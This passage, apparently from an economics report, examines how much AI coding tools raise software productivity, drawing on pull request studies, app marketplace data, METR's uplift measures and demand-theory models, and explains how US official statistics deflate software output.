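How much of this increase AI caused is less clear. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started, and by about 50% at the level of use that developers had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, including people with no recorded AI use. AI could have caused that too, for example through automated reviewers that the whole firm shared, so in total AI multiplied pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.1. Two stricter statistical methods give only about 14% and 18% for the average effect of adoption, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

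The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number that added features roughly doubled, so the extra pull requests were not just old work cut into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

The firm's pull requests tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped mostly by using AI to review pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

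The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, the firm has removed a bottleneck at little cost. But reversals are a crude measure of quality. He and colleagues point out that counting them misses service failures and code that is hard to maintain, which may take longer to appear. The researchers also did not measure what the added code was worth to customers, so money per hour may have risen much less than the number of pull requests, which doubled.

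### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies, with no significant rise in reversals. This looks more optimistic than Chen and Stratton's results because the study stops at merged code. Chen and Stratton also found a large rise in pull requests, but the number of finished issues and projects barely moved.

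The studies also cover different people. Demirer and colleagues measured individuals who had chosen to use a tool, while Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including employees who never opened it. At He and colleagues' company, heavy users roughly tripled their pull requests within nine months, and light users saw no gain. However, people who were already productive may have chosen to use AI more. A company's average gain therefore depends on how many heavy users it has.

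The age of the code also matters. Pull requests at that company rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A startup with a new program may gain much more from the same tool than a bank with a twenty-year-old program.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to double its pull requests, and a study of only the first few weeks would have found little more than the initial 12%. The data in Chen and Stratton's August version end in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for only a short time. Their estimate of finished work could rise as those firms gain experience and change how they review code.

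Researchers disagree about whether developers' gains from AI grow because the models improve or because developers get more practice. Demirer and colleagues followed a group of developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models were responsible. A study by He and colleagues found instead that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new release. That test of new releases is weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release studied, and better models may have helped the whole firm at once. A company that adopts late will catch up quickly if better models drive the gains, but will need months of use to see the full effect if practice does.

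### Released software without users

Demirer and colleagues studied whether people use the additional software, with data from four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They counted the new apps each month and measured how much people used them in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and ratings on the App Store because Apple does not publish download numbers. They left out large platform owners such as Google and Microsoft, whose apps often come preinstalled.

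| Marketplace | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | Share of new apps with very few users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | Flat | Up from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025; about 60,000 in mid-2026 | Flat | Up slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 in mid-2026 | Falling, as before AI agents | Up from 18% to 31% |

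"Very few" means fewer than 10 ratings on the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on Chrome. The release of new programs did not speed up on SourceForge, possibly because its developers use AI less. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020, and began to recover at about the time agents became popular.

More new apps than before may be finding a small audience, even though a smaller share of them do. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%. A rise of half in the number of new apps would be enough to offset that drop, and Apple's monthly total has at least doubled. Total ratings stayed flat, though, so the average new app now attracts fewer users.

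Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. The additional apps may be poor. AI makes it cheap to build something good enough to publish, but developers still have to test it, polish it and adjust it to what people want. Lower costs may also attract projects that nobody would have thought worth building before. Alternatively, the apps may be as good as before, but people don't find them. Users discover apps through search results, recommendations and friends, and none of these expands just because more apps exist. In that case, new apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, much as the ten agencies competed for a fixed $1 million.

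The two explanations call for different responses from a business. If an app is poor, its developer can use the time saved on coding to test and improve it. If attention is scarce, a better app may still go unnoticed, and the developer has to spend more on advertising or find customers some other way. Little of the saving on coding would then remain as profit.

Early use is also a limited measure of value. Three months may be too short for a good app to become known, and ratings and downloads don't show what customers paid. A small app for beekeepers could earn more than a free game with thousands of downloads. The data also cover only new apps, so they miss improvements to existing ones, such as new features in the dental team's program.

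The marketplaces also don't cover software that companies buy from business suppliers or build for themselves. Finding users for this software is less of a problem, because an employer can tell its staff which program to use. The grocery chain's new stock-ordering program would have users on its first day, but that alone would not make it worth building.

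## Why does faster work add less value than the speed suggests?

Teams tend to build the most valuable things first, so the hours that AI saves often go to less valuable work. Suppose the grocery chain's developers keep a backlog, a list of features they could build next, and managers have estimated what each one is worth. Each feature takes 500 hours to build without AI, and the team has 1,000 hours this quarter. All the figures are illustrative.

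| Feature | Worth to the chain | Without AI | At twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | $100,000 | Built | Built |
| Delivery schedules | $60,000 | Built | Built |
| Shelf labels | $30,000 | – | Built |
| Supplier reports | $15,000 | – | Built |
| Staff noticeboard | $5,000 | – | – |
| Total value built | | $160,000 | $205,000 |

With AI, the team builds four features instead of two, but their total value rises by only 28%. Further speed would add little, because at two and a half times the old speed the team finishes the whole list, worth $210,000, and then needs new ideas more than faster coding.

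If an hour costs $100, supplier reports cost $25,000 to build even with AI but bring in only $15,000, so the chain does best to stop after shelf labels. It then spends $75,000 for $190,000 of value, a surplus of $115,000 compared with $60,000 before. Of that $55,000 increase, $50,000 comes from building the two best features in half the time, and only $5,000 comes from the extra feature. As before, the $50,000 is a real saving only if the chain cuts or reuses the spare hours.

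All of this assumes that managers can tell which features are valuable. If they picked at random, a feature would be worth $42,000 on average no matter when the team built it, so doubling the speed would double the expected value. Real teams probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, distinguished three measures of what AI does for a worker. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose to do now that they have AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable their total output has become. METR expects the measures to fall in this order:

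uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and needs an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Before AI, the engineer writes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, so the day now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

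| Illustrative case | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts a pull request from 1 hour to ½ | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| AI cuts a pull request from 5 hours to 1 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |

In the example, the value uplift must be between 1.33 and 1.5. It is at least 1.33 because, with AI, the engineer could finish the old mix in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, and has no reason to choose a worse mix. It is at most 1.5 because, without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, so the mix they chose instead must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one.

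This argument assumes that workers choose the mix of tasks that produces the most value, that they know how long each task takes, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the result from these assumptions. METR adds that real workers may misjudge how much AI helps them, or spend time on a tool now to learn it for later. If this changes their mix of tasks enough, uplift on new tasks could be lower than uplift on old tasks.

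The assumption about doubling doesn't hold for the grocery chain's backlog, because the chain has no use for a second stock-ordering program. AI makes every feature twice as fast to build, so uplift is 2 on both old and new tasks, but dollar value rises by a factor of only 1.28. Cunningham and Whitfill also define value uplift in hours, as how much longer the same value would have taken to produce without AI. The team would have needed 2,000 hours to build $205,000 worth of features without AI, so this measure is 2. The dollar measure is closer to what a business earns, and it can be lower than every measure of speed.

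Economists met a similar problem when they measured the cost of living. If beef gets cheaper, households buy more of it, so the measured saving depends on whether statisticians price the old shopping basket or the new one. The old basket understates the saving and the new one overstates it. In 1924 the economist Konüs described how the true figure lies between the two, and METR's inequality is the same result with hours in place of prices.

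### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill also show the three measures on a demand curve for a single task. The vertical axis is the number of hours the task takes, and the horizontal axis is how many times a person does it. When AI cuts the hours, the gain in value is the area to the left of the curve between the old time and the new time. Multiplying the hours saved per task by the old number of tasks gives a rectangle smaller than this area, and multiplying by the new number gives a larger one.

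Suppose an analyst builds two dashboards a year at ten hours each. AI cuts the time to one hour each, and the analyst now builds 20 a year. Saving nine hours per dashboard comes to 18 hours a year if we count only the original two dashboards, and 180 if we count all 20. If the demand curve is a straight line, the true gain is 99 hours.

Now suppose the analyst built no dashboards when each took ten hours, and would have built none until the time fell to an hour and a half. The calculation on new tasks still gives a saving of 180 hours. But each dashboard is worth only an hour and a half of the analyst's other work and takes an hour to build, so the gain is half an hour per dashboard, or ten hours for all 20.

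Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because it has become faster. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) explains the idea with a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. A Toyota buyer who switches gets a better car but would never have paid the Cadillac's old price, so the drop in price overstates the benefit. One of the two economists began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, and he had built almost none before, so Cunningham and Whitfill infer that the apps were worth little compared with that effort.

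That inference alone is weaker than it looks, because a person who won't spend three months on an app may still think it is worth two months of work. The stronger evidence is that he still didn't make the apps after earlier AI tools had made them much quicker to build.

### A small part of the job gets much faster

AI usually speeds up part of a job and leaves the rest alone. Suppose it makes some tasks β times faster, and those tasks take up a share s of a worker's time. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest of the job. If the worker divides the time sensibly, Cunningham shows that output rises by a factor of

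[(1 − s) + s × β^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When the tasks are perfect complements (σ close to zero), the worker needs them in fixed proportions and the formula becomes 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ β]. If work that took four hours of a 40-hour week goes five times faster, the same work takes 36.8 hours, and output per hour rises by 8.7%. When the tasks are perfect substitutes (σ very large), the worker does only the faster task and output is multiplied by β. When σ is 1, the formula becomes β^s, and the share of time spent on each task stays the same.

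The table gives Cunningham's results for a fivefold speedup on 10% of a worker's time.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Very large (perfect substitutes) | 400% | – |

The 400% figure has little bearing on a software company, because more typing can't replace deciding what to build. The two columns differ because workers reallocate their time. With an elasticity of 2, they shift towards the faster tasks, so tasks that take 10% of their time now took only about 2% before, which left little to speed up. With perfect complements, tasks that take 10% now took about 36% before. A company that measures how much time its developers spend with AI today also needs to know how much time those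 tasks took before.

A business can work out the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) if it knows what share of developers' time the sped-up tasks took before and after AI. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster and their share of a developer's time rises from 10% to 20%. The ratio of time on those tasks to time on everything else rises from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. In the model, that factor equals 5^(σ−1), so σ is about 1.5 and total output has risen by 26%. Cunningham warns against relying on a constant elasticity when the speedup is this large, and would prefer to trace the whole demand curve.

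Cunningham gives the example of a researcher who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. If the researcher also spent five minutes a day on such reviews before AI, the elasticity is 1 and the formula gives a gain of about 5%, even though the researcher seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

METR uses the same reasoning to question an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who calculated for Anthropic in 2025 that its Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They measured a fivefold speedup on requests people sent to Claude, then assumed it applied to all the tasks for which people regularly use Claude, which make up about 11% of all work when weighted by wages. Translators, for example, may ask Claude for the passages it handles well and do the rest by hand, so METR thinks the fivefold gain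 does not apply to all their translating and the 17% is probably too high.

### Timing developers at work

Most direct measurements of AI's effect on developers cover speed on new tasks. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Those estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while most colleagues ran little more than one.

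METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the gain in value. The AI model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but they tended to be too high, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against. Staff also chose which tasks to give Claude. METR checked eight of one person's pull requests and found that 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated hours, were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. In an Anthropic survey, staff said the same of 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including "nice-to-have" tools such as interactive dashboards.

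Work other than coding reduces the gain further. In METR's illustration, a researcher codes four times faster for four hours and spends the other four in meetings, for an overall multiplier of 2.5. By Cunningham's formula, output rises that much only if coding and meetings are perfect complements. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output doubles, and if it is 2, output rises by 60%.

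The research group Epoch AI applied METR's method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This again measures speed on tasks that people chose because they had AI.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems by deciding at random which tasks developers may do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) considers the newer data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they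 had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. These omissions probably make the measured speedup too small, but the withheld tasks may include Cadillac tasks, where a tenfold speedup adds little value.

### Asking people about value

Since speed can mislead, METR tried asking about value directly. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and three about value. Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* (2026) prints the value questions, which in shortened form are:

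- How many months would you have needed without AI to "deliver equally valuable work" to last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of your present value could you still produce "if AI tools became unavailable"?

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

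METR designed the question about fractions to give the same answer as the one about months, and was surprised when it didn't. The Financial Times reports that the question about fractions gave the lowest estimates. The grocery chain's backlog may show why. Its team would need two months without AI to match one month with it, an uplift of 2. But in one month without AI, it could still produce $160,000 of the $205,000 it produces with AI, or 78%, an uplift of 1.28. Respondents who do their most valuable work first should give different answers to the two questions, even if they estimate perfectly.

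METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. The staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had overestimated AI's help in the 2025 experiment. METR also examined seven people who had estimated a value gain of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Two others described results that METR found hard to believe. Another did seem to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, but METR thought this had increased quantity more than value.

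Individual workers may also be the wrong people to ask. The Financial Times newsletter points out that people in a company depend on each other, so no one person can see the full value of their own work. It suggests asking managers and, where possible, customers. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a software development platform, showing that review and testing took longer and incidents tripled compared with a baseline of low AI use. A developer who ships more features but leaves a colleague to deal with the failures could honestly report a large personal gain.

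### Eight times the code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much more valuable a researcher's total output would be if the extra code were as good as the old.

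Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, an eightfold speedup in coding raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other elasticities barely change the result.

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
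|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code would then have required an enormous speedup, which also freed hours for everything else. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel for an eightfold increase in code, but Kwa notes that this is partly a mathematical coincidence and would not hold for every increase.

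The estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and he names three ways the truth could be below 2:

- AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers' changes were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, though the data allow anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code and researcher output of 1.84 to 2.08 times.
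- Researchers may write a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of every task in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check.
- People may spend more time coding than is good for the research, because coding with agents is fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, takes these problems more seriously and objects to concluding so much from one number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an increase in researcher output of about 1.6 times.

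How much useful code really increased also affects how Kwa's result fits with that of Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They needed an elasticity of 0.25 to explain why so little extra code reached GitHub releases. Kwa considers anything below 0.5 implausible, since coding would have to be more than 23 times faster. But if useful code increased only 2.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be about six times faster, which is easier to believe.

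Kwa also gives reasons why the gain could be larger. If AI made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output on projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording should exclude Cadillac tasks, but the figure relies on people's own estimates, and Anthropic expects the true one was somewhat lower.

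An AI company may speed up less than its individual researchers do, because research also needs computing power. By one estimate that Kwa cites, 2.83 times the researcher output would make research progress about 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, it said the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

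### Work that was out of reach

Contrary to the assumption so far, the tasks that people add after adopting AI can be worth more than the ones they already did, because some valuable projects were previously too expensive. Suppose the grocery chain has long wanted software that forecasts sales of every product in every shop. The software would be worth $400,000, but building it without AI would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million. With AI, it takes 500 hours. In one quarter, the team could build the forecasts along with stock ordering and delivery schedules, which still take half as long as they did without AI. The total would be worth $560,000, or 3.5 times the original $160,000.

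Uplift on old tasks is still 2 in this case, so timing the team on its usual work would miss most of the gain. Uplift on new tasks is 11, because the quarter's work would have taken 11,000 hours without AI, but that figure greatly overstates the gain. METR acknowledges that speed measures can fail to capture higher-value work that AI makes possible. Timing can't distinguish a project like this from a Cadillac task, so the company has to ask what the result is worth.

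Anthropic describes a possible example from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had put off this kind of cleanup, so it evidently didn't think it was worth four years of an engineer's time. Customers who used to run into the errors may still value the fixes highly, but Anthropic doesn't give a dollar value for them.

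Many users say AI lets them do new things. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) classifies open-ended answers from users of its personal accounts. Among those who mentioned an effect on productivity, 48% described being able to do a wider range of work and 40% described working faster. For example, a delivery driver was starting an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music app. Anthropic didn't ask directly about either kind of gain, and users who answer an AI company's survey are likely to be enthusiasts. A wider range of work can include projects that earn nothing.

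Public records of discoveries provide evidence that doesn't depend on what users say. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of software security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. Finding such a flaw before attackers do can be worth far more than the hours it takes. In mathematics, a researcher working with Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's list of mathematical problems for the twenty-first century. Nobody knows how long that would have taken without AI, so the speedup can't be calculated.

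METR's data also show diminishing returns. Reports of more severe flaws generally rose less than reports of minor ones. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws marked as AI discoveries were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while all reported flaws rose by 45%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often start to use a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

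## How do official statistics separate software output from software prices?

Statisticians measure software output much as they measure furniture output, by dividing sales revenue by a price index, called a deflator. If revenue from accounting programs rises by 10% in a year while their prices fall by 5%, real output rises by about 16% (1.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.16).

Estimated growth in software output depends heavily on the price index used. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts, the official record of what the country produces and spends, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes BEA's figures on a site called FRED. According to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, businesses spent $187.7 billion on custom software (programs that outside developers write to order) in 2020 and $249.9 billion in 2023, a rise of 33%. The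 table converts that rise into real output using three different price indexes, then into output per hour, assuming for illustration that developers' hours rose by 20%.

| Price index | Price change per year | Rise in real output, 2020–2023 | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices (illustrative) | 0% | 33% | 11% |
| BEA's index | −1.4% | 39% | 16% |
| Faster fall (illustrative) | −6.4% | 62% | 35% |

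BEA's index comes from FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. The faster fall comes from Fleming (2024), *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, which estimated that rate for 2015–2021 rather than for these years. Money per hour rises by 11% in every row because dividing revenue by hours needs no price index, so disagreements about software prices affect only the estimate of output per hour.

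### How BEA prices software

BEA sorts the software that businesses use into three kinds. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its methods handbook, gives the source of the spending data and the deflator for each.

| Kind of software | Source of the dollar figure | Deflator |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged, sold to many customers | Sellers' receipts | BLS producer price index for software publishing except games, lowered to allow for better quality |
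| Custom | Sellers' receipts | Weighted average of the packaged index and an index of developers' pay and other costs, adjusted for productivity |
| In-house | Sum of the costs of production | The custom index |

The producer price index tracks what software companies charge for the same products over time, so it can miss improvements between versions. BEA compared such indexes with hedonic indexes, which estimate statistically how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. According to Fleming, BEA adjusts for the difference by lowering the packaged software index by 3.192% every year.

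A fixed allowance doesn't change with how fast developers work. If the dental team's fee and number of subscribers stayed the same, BEA's method, applied to this team alone, would show real output growing by 3.3% a year whether the team shipped 30 features a month or 60.

BLS makes its own quality adjustment when a new version is very different from the old one. It asks the company what the improvements cost to develop and how many licences of the previous version it sold, then treats the cost per licence as payment for better quality. Suppose a company sold 500,000 licences of a program at $100, then spent $5 million on improvements and raised the price to $110. The improvements cost $10 per licence, so BLS records no price increase. If AI lets the company build the same improvements for $2.5 million, the adjustment shrinks to $5 and BLS records a 5% increase, although customers pay the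 same and get the same program.

When versions differ only minimally, BLS compares their prices directly, so a subscription program that gains one small feature every week might never trigger a quality adjustment, however much it improves over a year.

The price index for custom software allows for productivity differently. Rising pay for programmers pushes the index up, and BEA subtracts an estimate of how much more they produce. According to the handbook, this estimate comes mainly from BLS's index of multifactor productivity, which measures growth in output beyond what extra hours, equipment and other inputs explain. Fleming adds that since 2007 BEA has combined the BLS index with its own estimate for custom software, and that the method uses a fixed annual average. If so, a sudden gain from coding agents would not lower the price index until BEA changed the average.

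### In-house software at cost

BEA values in-house software at what it cost to make. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in each industry by their wages, and halves the result because it assumes they spend only half their time on new or significantly improved software. It then adds other employment costs, purchased supplies and services, and the cost of using equipment.

Under this rule, if AI tools halve the hours needed to write the grocery chain's stock-ordering program, recorded spending on it also halves, although the chain gets the same program. The table adds a second program and a 2% fall in BEA's price index, and counts only wage costs.

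| Illustrative case | Without AI | With AI, one program | With AI, two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Recorded spending | $32,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| Recorded real output | $32,000 | $16,300 | $32,700 |
| Recorded output per hour | $80 | $82 | $82 |
| Programs per 400 hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the chain uses the spare hours to build a second program of the same size, its spending doesn't change and almost none of the gain appears in the statistics. Whether the chain builds one program or two, true output per hour has doubled, but recorded output per hour has risen by 2%. Valuing software at cost would still measure output correctly if the price index fell by half, because $16,000 divided by 0.5 is $32,000. The productivity adjustment in the index therefore matters more than the cost rule.

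Economists criticised earlier versions of the index for following programmers' pay without allowing for rising productivity. The current version has still fallen slowly. The in-house software index in FRED fell from 109.5 in 1985 to 100 in 2017, about 9% in 32 years.

Custom software has a market price, but hourly contracts can produce the same error. If an agency that charges by the hour finishes the same job twice as fast, the restaurant's bill halves. If the price index for custom software barely moves, recorded real output also falls by about half. Hourly work may be common, since computer systems design firms earned 97% of their revenue from labour services, according to the 2017 Economic Census, which Fleming cites.

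AI could also make BEA's cost estimates less accurate. According to its handbook, BEA estimates spending on supplies and services from the past ratio of that spending to pay, mostly using the Economic Census, which takes place every five years. If a company cuts programmers' hours and spends the savings on AI subscriptions, its costs stay the same, but BEA's estimate falls until the ratio is updated. For the latest quarters, BEA extrapolates from employment in four computer-related industries, so layoffs at software publishers could lower the first estimates of what grocers and banks spend developing their own software.

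BEA revised parts of this method in its 2023 comprehensive update. BEA (2023) listed improved measures of investment in in-house software among the changes. The newsletter Apricitas Economics reported that the update also included quality adjustments for cloud computing prices.

### How fast have software prices fallen?

Fleming reports that the official price index for business software fell by 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. According to Fleming, the economists Byrne and Corrado estimated in 2017 that software prices had fallen much faster, by 5.5% a year from 1994 to 2004, 3.5% from 2004 to 2008 and 4.1% from 2008 to 2014. The official index fell by about 1.7% a year over most of that last period.

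Fleming's own estimate covers the software that a company's IT department delivers to the rest of the company. Since the department doesn't sell this software, Fleming estimates a shadow price, which is what one more unit effectively costs the company:

change in shadow price = change in the average price of inputs − growth in multifactor productivity

The inputs are developers' labour, computers and communications equipment, purchased software, cloud services, open-source software (which anyone may use and change for free) and services from abroad. For equipment and licences that the company owns, Fleming uses the yearly cost of using them, which depends on interest and how quickly they lose value. Fleming weights each input by its share of total cost. From 2015 to 2021, the average price of the inputs fell by 4.3% a year.

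To estimate productivity, Fleming assumes that developers in IT departments improve at the same rate as developers at software companies, because they use the same tools and methods and often move between the two. Output per developer at software companies rose by 6.7% a year. Fleming attributes 4.6 percentage points of that to developers having more equipment, software and services to work with, and the remaining 2.1 points to multifactor productivity. The shadow price therefore fell by 4.3 + 2.1, or 6.4% a year. The official index fell by 2.0% a year in the same period, so Fleming concludes that it understated the decline by 4.4 percentage points.

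BEA tries to measure the price of software, while Fleming measures the cost of running a whole IT department, including its computers and networks. About two-thirds of Fleming's decline comes from cheaper inputs, and labour accounts for only about 15% of the costs. Much of the difference from the official index therefore reflects what each index covers. The falling shadow price doesn't show that developers build features 6.4% more cheaply each year.

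The estimate also relies on the statistics it is meant to correct. Fleming calculates output per developer by dividing software companies' revenue by a deflator built from BLS producer prices. If software prices actually fell faster than BLS recorded, output per developer also grew faster than Fleming calculated, and the shadow price should have fallen further than estimated.

The gap varies by period. From 2010 to 2015, Fleming's index rose by 0.7% a year while the official index fell by 1.7%. Over 2007–2021, the gap was 2.4 points. An earlier version, The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, put it at 6.5 points for 2015–2020. Byrne and Corrado's estimates support the view that the official index fell too slowly, but the 4.4-point figure is much less certain than its decimal place suggests.

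With the price index from Fleming's research, which BEA funded, real business spending on software grew by 15.8% a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 11.4% in the official figures, and growth in the whole economy was 0.1 points a year higher. The choice of index also affects the 9.3% annual growth in real software output that TPRI reported, which matches the official figure for 2007–2023. If prices fell by 1.8% a year, spending in dollars grew by roughly 7.3% a year. If they fell by 4.2% a year, as Fleming estimates for 2007–2021, the same spending would mean real growth of about 12% a year.

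All these estimates cover years before coding agents became common, so they cannot show how much AI has cut the cost of software.

### Money and output since 2022

Fleming's data also include output per worker, measured as real revenue per software developer, programmer and tester at US software companies. It grew by an average of 3.1% a year from 2002 to 2020, but fell by 0.8% a year from 2010 to 2015, when companies were hiring quickly, and rose by 6.1% a year from 2015 to 2020.

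Money per hour is output per hour multiplied by price, so one can compare their growth for custom software without knowing how many hours developers worked. The table uses the price index above and FRED's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. The dollar figure for 2024 is real spending multiplied by the price index.

| Custom software | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
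| Spending ($ billion) | 238.2 | 261.0 | +9.6% |
| Price index (2017 = 100) | 89.2 | 88.6 | −0.6% |
| Real output (billions of 2017 dollars) | 267.1 | 294.5 | +10.2% |

If hours stayed the same, money per hour rose by 9.6% and output per hour by 10.2%. If hours rose by 5%, the increases were 4.4% and 5.0%. Either way, the two measures rose at nearly the same rate in the official figures, over two years in which AI coding tools spread rapidly. The price index for in-house software was also nearly flat, at 89.6 in 2022 and 89.8 in 2023, according to FRED. If prices had instead fallen by 6.4% a year, real output of custom software would have grown by 25%, and output per hour would have risen much faster than money per hour. These figures measure what US businesses buy, so they only approximate what US software companies produce, some of which goes abroad.

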